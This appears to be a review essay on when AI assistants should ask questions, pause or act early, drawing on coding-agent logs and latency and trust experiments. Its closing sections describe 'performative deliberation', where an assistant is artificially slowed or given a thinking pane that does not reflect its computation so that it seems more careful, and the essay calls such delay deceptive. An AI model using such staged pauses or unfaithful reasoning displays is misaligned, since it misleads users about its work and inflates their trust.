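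Independent data are less favourable. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) covers almost 18,000 sessions, up to September 2026, from open-source developers who agreed to publish their logs. Claude Code stopped to ask in only about 3% of turns, while users interrupted it in 3.5% to 5.2%. After about 46% of prompts, users corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure.

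Baumann and colleagues were surprised that the agent asked so much less often than Anthropic had reported. The two studies cover different users and mostly different months. About 16% of the SWE-chat sessions also come from one project, run by the company that makes the logging tool. It isn't clear from the evidence which of these differences matters most.

A question rate of 3% and a pushback rate of 46% don't prove that the agent asks too little. If users have to correct it 46% of the time, asking first saves them time only if a question takes less than 46% as long as a correction and the answer prevents the correction. No question to the user would prevent an ordinary bug. The pushback rate is also approximate, because the language model that labelled the prompts agreed with people on only 79 of 100 test cases.

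An assistant can sometimes give users a chance to object without asking a question, by showing them its plan. In the SWE-chat logs, presenting a finished plan made up only 0.1% of agents' tool calls, but it was the last step before 14.7% of the interruptions.

The number of questions an assistant asks is also a poor measure of their quality. In a single project to speed up graphics-chip code, *Ask, Don't Equip* (2026) counted 35 formal questions from the agent, 24 of which offered the option of accepting the current result or stopping. The human's questions were more useful because, at the turning points the paper examines, they prompted the agent to take measurements it could have taken earlier without being asked.

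### What simulated users cannot show

REVOIR, CIGAsk and the method by Deng and colleagues all used simulated users, and the designers chose how helpful those users would be. CIGAsk's user always knows what it means and cooperates. Deng and colleagues made theirs reveal information only in reply to a specific question, because a more generous user would have let the model earn rewards by asking vague questions. Neither design shows how a person in a hurry would answer.

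The REVOIR researchers simulated an inattentive user who sometimes answered questions with replies such as "Just go with your best guess." As these replies became more common, the answers of models that decided for themselves when to ask got worse, while REVOIR's held up. But the simulated user gave these replies at random, whereas a real person may be more likely to brush off the fifth question than the first, or may stop using the assistant. The simulated users also had a fixed goal, but real users sometimes change their minds, as happened in about 5% to 8% of the SWE-chat sessions.

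Developers have started to build simulated users from the SWE-chat logs. This should make the simulated users' requests and complaints more realistic, but the agents in those logs rarely asked anything, so the logs contain few examples of how people respond to questions.

*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) analyses logs of 20,574 coding sessions, but it can count only the problems that developers visibly corrected, not those they quietly worked around. The logs also cannot show what would have happened if the agent had asked before making a mistake, or had gone ahead instead of asking. To find out, researchers would have to randomly vary how readily an agent asks real users questions, then measure the total time those users spend answering, correcting and waiting.

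## How do delay and early action change users' trust?

The calculations so far count a second of waiting as a second lost, regardless of how the user feels about the wait. But a delay or a wrong start can also change how users see the assistant, and a user who thinks less of it may turn down its next offer of help, which then saves no time.

### Trust, reliance and the sense of control

Human-factors researchers distinguish trust, an attitude towards an assistant under uncertainty, from reliance, a choice about what to do. In the kitchen, a user who rates the assistant six out of seven for trustworthiness is expressing trust, and a user who lets it make the tea is relying on it. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) sets out this distinction and adds that conversation records show what users say next but mostly not what they privately believe. The sense of control, which psychologists call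 the sense of agency, is the feeling of causing what happens.

Users' trust, reliance, speed and sense of control can change separately. In *PaperTrail* (2026), 26 people used a language model to answer questions about research papers, with and without an interface that matched the model's claims to evidence. They reported trusting the model less when they used the interface, but their reliance on it did not change significantly. In Javdani and colleagues' grasping experiment, people finished sooner with early help but felt less in control. Reliance can also rise because people have no alternative. *Elicitation of trustworthiness requirements for highly dexterous teleoperation systems with signal latency* points out that someone steering a robot in space has to leave more of the work to the robot as the signal delay grows, whether or not they trust it more.

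### Lag inside a movement

*The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues, 2026) summarises decades-old guidance on how fast computers should respond. A response within about 0.1 seconds feels instant, one within about 1 second doesn't interrupt the user's train of thought, and after about 10 seconds attention drifts. In *The Need for Speed in AI* (2023), the usability specialist Jakob Nielsen argued that these limits still apply to AI tools because they come from the human brain. The limits are rough guides, and the shortest and longest concern different kinds of delay. Someone dragging an object or steering an arm needs to see each movement to make the next one, while someone who has sent a message has finished their turn.

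In *The Effects of Communication Delay on Human Performance and Neurocognitive Responses* (2025), people drove a mobile robot remotely with varying delays. Their speed and steering accuracy first dropped significantly when the delay rose from 200 to 300 milliseconds. Judging by the reported statistics, the study had only ten participants, but older work points to a similar range. *High-Level Teleoperation System for Aerial Exploration of Indoor Environments* reports that Held and colleagues found people essentially unable to adapt to delays as short as 0.3 seconds. With such delays, people stopped experiencing the robot's movements as their own. Ferrell found that operators cope by making a small movement, waiting to see the result and moving again.

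*Predictive Wand* (2023) also found that lag reduced both performance and the sense of control. A faster signal may partly remedy this, even when the action cannot be faster. In *Sensory manipulation as a countermeasure to robot teleoperation delays*, people worked with visual delays of up to 1 second. When a haptic device let them feel the action as soon as they started it, they finished sooner and tended to perceive a shorter delay.

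An assistant that shares control of a robot arm therefore can't use the 3-second calculations in the kitchen example if the arm has to wait for them. Javdani and colleagues' controller is fast enough to avoid this problem. An assistant with slower inference could let the arm follow the joystick until the calculation is ready, then add its help.

### A pause before an answer

Tan and colleagues tested longer delays with 240 people who each used a chatbot for three writing tasks. Each person did either creative tasks, such as inventing a slogan, or advice tasks, such as helping a colleague who struggles to concentrate at home. The chatbot's first words appeared 2, 9 or 20 seconds after every prompt, depending on the person's group, and the rest followed at a fixed speed.

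| Delay | Thoughtfulness (1 to 7) | Noticed a delay |
|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 5.76 | 27% |
| 9 seconds | 6.09 | 66% |
| 20 seconds | 6.11 | 82% |

People rated the 2-second answers less thoughtful than the slower ones. They also rated them less useful than the 9-second answers (6.19 against 6.44), but usefulness ratings did not differ reliably between the 2-second and 20-second answers. Trust ratings did not differ reliably across the groups, with averages between 5.80 and 6.19. People in the slower groups sent about as many prompts and copied about as much text as people in the fastest group.

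GPT-4o wrote all the answers, and the program held each one back until the set time had passed, so the delay did not improve them. The ratings therefore show how people interpret a pause, not how much an assistant gains by deliberating. Of the 140 people who noticed a delay and described its effect, about 31% took it as a sign that the system was thinking or processing, while about 45% said it made little or no difference. Another 14% suspected a technical problem, mostly after the longest waits. One person who waited 20 seconds for advice wondered "if my internet cut off".

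Behaviour may have stayed the same because the total wait was short. People sent five or six prompts on average, so even the longest delay added about two minutes to a typical 25-minute session. They also had no deadline and nothing else to attend to. Someone waiting for an assistant to make tea, by contrast, can give up and make it themselves. In *Towards Fluent Interaction with Cyber-Physical Architecture* (2026), a participant imagining a robotic room said they would take over if a command took too long: "okay, whatever, I will do it."

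### When slowness counts against the assistant

Other experiments have found the opposite effect. *Slow Search* (Teevan, Collins-Thompson and colleagues, 2013) cites research in which slightly slower web searches made people think much less of the results. *Slow response times undermine trust in algorithmic (but not human) predictions* (Efendić, van de Calseyde and Evans, 2020) reports seven studies with 1,928 people. In one, participants rated the accuracy of sales forecasts on a scale of 1 to 7. They gave a colleague's slow forecasts 4.85 and quick ones 3.34, but gave an algorithm's slow forecasts 4.69 and quick ones 4.91.

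Participants thought that slow forecasts had taken more effort, whether they came from a person or an algorithm. But 81% considered forecasting difficult for a person, and 79% considered it easy for an algorithm, so the algorithm's extra effort did not impress them. In two more studies, Efendić and colleagues described some predictions as very difficult because little information was available. Participants rated these predictions as more accurate when they were slow than when they were quick. The effect of difficulty did not differ reliably between human and algorithmic predictions.

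This could explain why Tan and colleagues' participants liked slower answers. Advice about a friend's career looks hard, so a pause seems appropriate, whereas people expect a computer to find a web page or a sales figure at once. The explanation is plausible but untested, because the experiments differed in the kind of program as well as the task. Efendić and colleagues' participants also read about the delay instead of experiencing it. They read that a prediction had come "immediately" or "after a long pause", or saw a number of seconds.

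Speed had a small effect on how people judged algorithms at first, but the effect grew. When people judged 12 football predictions from an algorithm that was always quick or always slow, the gap in perceived quality was 0.44 points on the first prediction and 0.78 on the last. Speed also affected choices in another study, where 200 people picked three predictions each and earned a small bonus for every one that came true. Quick predictions, shown as taking about 1 to 3 seconds, made up 63.5% of their choices, and the rest were shown as taking about 11 to 13 seconds.

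Maehigashi and Yamada (2023), in *Modeling Trust and Reliance with Wait Time in a Human-Robot Interaction*, tested waits of 1 to 20 seconds. For each of 40 photographs of faces, a partner announced how long it would need to name the emotion, and the participant chose whether to let it answer. The partner was supposedly an AI, a robot or a person. The 100 online participants trusted and relied on the partner less when the wait was longer. A second experiment, with 19 students facing a real robot, showed a weaker version of the same pattern. Wait length accounted for 7% of the variation in trust and 15% of the variation in reliance.

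Participants never saw the partner's answers, so they had little besides the waiting time to judge it by. They also knew the wait in advance, so someone who turned down a 20-second wait may have distrusted the robot or just wanted to finish sooner. Maehigashi and Yamada's statistical analysis suggests that lower trust explained part of the drop in reliance, but they did not vary trust separately, so impatience could have caused both.

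Filling a kettle looks easy, so a user who sees a robot stand still for six seconds first may think less of its help, even if the robot is working out whether they want tea or coffee. This assumes that Efendić and colleagues' findings about predictions also apply to physical help.

### Showing the thinking

Many chatbots fill the pause before an answer with text that describes their "thinking". In *Watching AI Think*, Cox, Martin-Lise and colleagues (2026) had 234 people ask a chatbot for help with a habit and with a difficult feeling. For five seconds before each answer, one group saw a pane with a statement about giving emotional support, and a second group saw a pane with a statement about relying on expert knowledge. A third group saw no pane.

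The statement about expertise raised the average score for understanding and trust from 62 to 72 out of 100, and the statement about emotional support raised the score for empathy from 46 to 56. Neither statement reliably changed how competent the chatbot seemed or whether people wanted to use it again. Some people said the emotional statements led them to expect a warmer or deeper answer than they got, and one was "irritated because it took too long".

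The statements in the pane did not affect the answers, because the program generated the statements separately and used the same instructions for the answers in every group. A user who trusted the advice more because the pane mentioned reliable knowledge was responding to a description that had no effect on the advice. The experiment also can't separate the effect of the text from the effect of the wait, because only the groups with a pane waited the extra five seconds. A fourth group with a blank five-second pause would have separated the two.

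*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) tested whether such text helps people tell right answers from wrong ones. High-school graduates judged a model's answers to university entrance problems that were too hard for most of them to check. Each saw eight answers, half of them wrong, and earned money for correct judgements. The table shows how often they accepted right and wrong answers. The figures for wrong answers were calculated from the paper's reported rates.

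| Shown with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% |
| The model's full reasoning | 76% | 55% |
| A summary of the reasoning | 65% | 52% |
| An argument for the answer | 75% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that full reasoning and one-sided arguments persuade people whether or not the answer is right. Their data support this better for one-sided arguments than for full reasoning, which increased acceptance almost entirely for right answers. But with 25 people in each group, any of their percentages could easily be off by ten points. The most useful result is that only arguments on both sides clearly increased acceptance of right answers and reduced acceptance of wrong ones.

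### Help that comes too soon

An assistant that acts early avoids delay but may take a decision away from the user. In *Initiative in Robot Assistance during Collaborative Task Execution*, Baraglia, Cakmak and colleagues (2016) had 18 people work at a table with a robot that helped on request, when it detected that they needed help, or whenever it could. They worked with the robot most smoothly when it helped whenever it could, but they preferred asking for help to having the robot step in only when it detected a need.

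Trust also depends on how the assistant offers early help. In *Does It Affect You?* (2022), a robot tutor either waited for the learner to ask, notified them that help was available, suggested something or intervened directly. People trusted it least when it intervened, and only suggestions significantly increased trust over the session. Interventions did more harm when the robot timed them to the first signs of confusion or frustration on the learner's face. The researchers suggest that learners found this timing harder to understand. A kitchen assistant that reacts to a brief hesitation could have the same problem, even if the hesitation is good evidence of what the user wants.

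People also differ in how soon they want help. In *Pro²Assist* (2026), 20 people tried an assistant in augmented-reality glasses. 35% wanted help within a second, while most found longer delays acceptable. In *Analyzing Reluctance to Ask for Help When Cooperating With Robots* (2025), six of 20 people said that very prompt help can be annoying. One said that an expert would not like a robot to help "very soon". Because these are stated preferences from small groups, they support letting users adjust the timing more strongly than they support any particular delay.

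### After a wrong start

The experiment that comes closest to testing a wrong early action is *Examining the Effects of Anticipatory Robot Assistance on Human Decision Making*. Ninety-nine people chose objects for a robot arm to fetch. The robot predicted each choice from their gaze and then moved towards the predicted object, moved away from it or stayed still until they had chosen. Trends in the data and participants' comments suggested that the early movement changed some people's decisions. But the experiment was about choices rather than trust, and moving away from a correctly predicted object is different from reaching for the wrong one by mistake.

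Evidence on errors in general suggests that a wrong start could do lasting damage to trust. Efendić and colleagues cite repeated findings that people are especially wary of algorithms after seeing them fail. *Elicitation of trustworthiness requirements* describes trust as easy to lose and much harder to regain. Researchers have also tested ways for robots to repair trust after errors, including an experiment on physical repairs after repeated mistakes, cited in *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability* (2026). There is no test of whether people judge a reasonable early guess as harshly as a blunder, or whether correcting the guess, such as by putting the tea back and fetching the coffee, restores their trust.

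The answer could change what the assistant should do. In the earlier comparison, reaching for the tea caddy was better than asking a 5-second question. Suppose a wrong start also makes the user more likely to refuse help next time, and let R be the value, in seconds, of the help lost this way. The assistant is wrong 55% of the time and each correction takes 6 seconds, so acting first now costs:

0.55 × (6 + R)

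This exceeds 5 seconds when R is more than about 3.1. If the next offer of help is worth 49.5 seconds, asking becomes the better choice once the chance of refusal rises by just over six percentage points, provided the question does not also annoy the user.

### Putting trust into the decision

Delay and trust can enter the same calculation through the chance that the user accepts the help. Let p be the probability that the help suits the user's goal. The expected value of offering it after a delay is:

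p × A × gain − (1 − p) × B × loss − cost of waiting

Here A is the chance that the user accepts suitable help, and B is the chance that they accept unsuitable help. Both may depend on the delay and the task.

Suppose the kitchen assistant offers its help instead of going ahead, and the user accepts 90% of suitable offers and 50% of unsuitable ones. Immediately offering to boil the kettle is worth 45.2 seconds. If the assistant first runs both calculations, it can offer to make the right hot drink, which is worth 50.7 seconds after subtracting the 6-second wait. But if the pause makes the user think less of the help and accept fewer than about 82% of suitable offers, the assistant should immediately offer to boil the kettle.

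A moderate delay can leave users better off than a short one if it makes them more likely to follow good advice. Suppose a chatbot's advice saves users 300 seconds when they follow it, and they follow it 80% of the time after a 2-second wait, 85% after 9 seconds and 75% after 20 seconds. Subtracting the wait from the average time saved leaves 238, 246 and 205 seconds, so the 9-second wait is best even though the advice is the same. If users follow the advice 80% of the time whatever the delay, the results are 238, 231 and 220 seconds, and the fastest answer is best. In Tan and colleagues' study, participants' ratings of usefulness resemble the first pattern, but their behaviour was closer to the second. A designer who converted the ratings directly into seconds saved would therefore be counting a benefit that nobody has yet observed.

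Greater acceptance is good only if the help is good. If the user always accepts, offering to grind coffee based on the assistant's original belief is worth −4 seconds. A pause that increased acceptance of suitable and unsuitable offers equally would make the result worse, so the assistant needs to know how delay affects A and B separately.

Most of these experiments cannot show whether delay affects trust in right and wrong answers differently. Tan and colleagues, like Cox and colleagues, varied what happened before the answer but not whether the answer was right. Maehigashi and Yamada hid the answers, and Palod and colleagues varied correctness but not delay. The exception is *Re-examining the role of time in human-algorithm interaction* (Park, 2020), which varied both an algorithm's speed and the quality of its advice on simple visual tasks. When the algorithm was slow, people followed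 good advice more and bad advice somewhat less. In interviews, participants said they had often used the wait to think about the task and compare their own estimate with the algorithm's.

That result suggests that a pause can improve people's judgement as well as their impression of the program. It may not apply to an assistant that is inferring a goal, because Park's participants could work on a problem while they waited, whereas a user who already knows they want tea has nothing to work out. None of these experiments varies both the delay and whether such an assistant's first action is right, so the effect of waiting on A and B in that setting is unknown.

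### May an assistant pause just to look careful?

Tan and colleagues suggest that developers of writing and research tools might deliberately slow down some answers. Efendić, in *A system's response time and its psychological consequences*, makes a similar proposal for organisations. He argues that because algorithmic predictions tend to be more accurate than human ones, organisations could adjust their timing to make staff trust them more. This could leave people better off if they would otherwise ignore good advice.

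The argument depends on the advice being good, but a fixed pause makes weak answers look more considered too. Tan told Washington Square News (2026), New York University's student newspaper, that designers who wanted a model to seem more powerful than it is "could just make it slow". Tan and colleagues also warn that beginners may be more likely than experts to trust slow answers too much. They use the term "performative deliberation" for hesitation or slow pacing that imitates mental effort and leads users to credit a system with reasoning it has not done.

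An assistant can have an honest reason to pause. It may still be computing, or it may be giving the user time to object before it deletes a file. It could also ask users to make their own estimate before it shows them an answer, which would give them the benefit that Park's participants described. These pauses still work when the assistant explains them. A delay that is only meant to impress stops working once the user knows the reason, which is good evidence that it is deceptive. If it adds seven seconds to each of six prompts, the user also waits 42 seconds longer for the same answers.

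Displayed thinking can meet the same standard if it describes something the program has done. A message such as "Analyzing your request…" is true while the program is analysing the request and false once the answer is ready. It is harder to ensure that longer accounts are accurate. Palod and colleagues cite research showing that even a model's full written reasoning may not reflect the computation behind its answer. An assistant can instead show the user something they can check. While the kettle heats, the kitchen assistant could say that it is boiling water because the user took a mug, and that it doesn't yet know whether they want tea or coffee. Saying this would take no extra time, and a user who wanted juice could tell it to stop.
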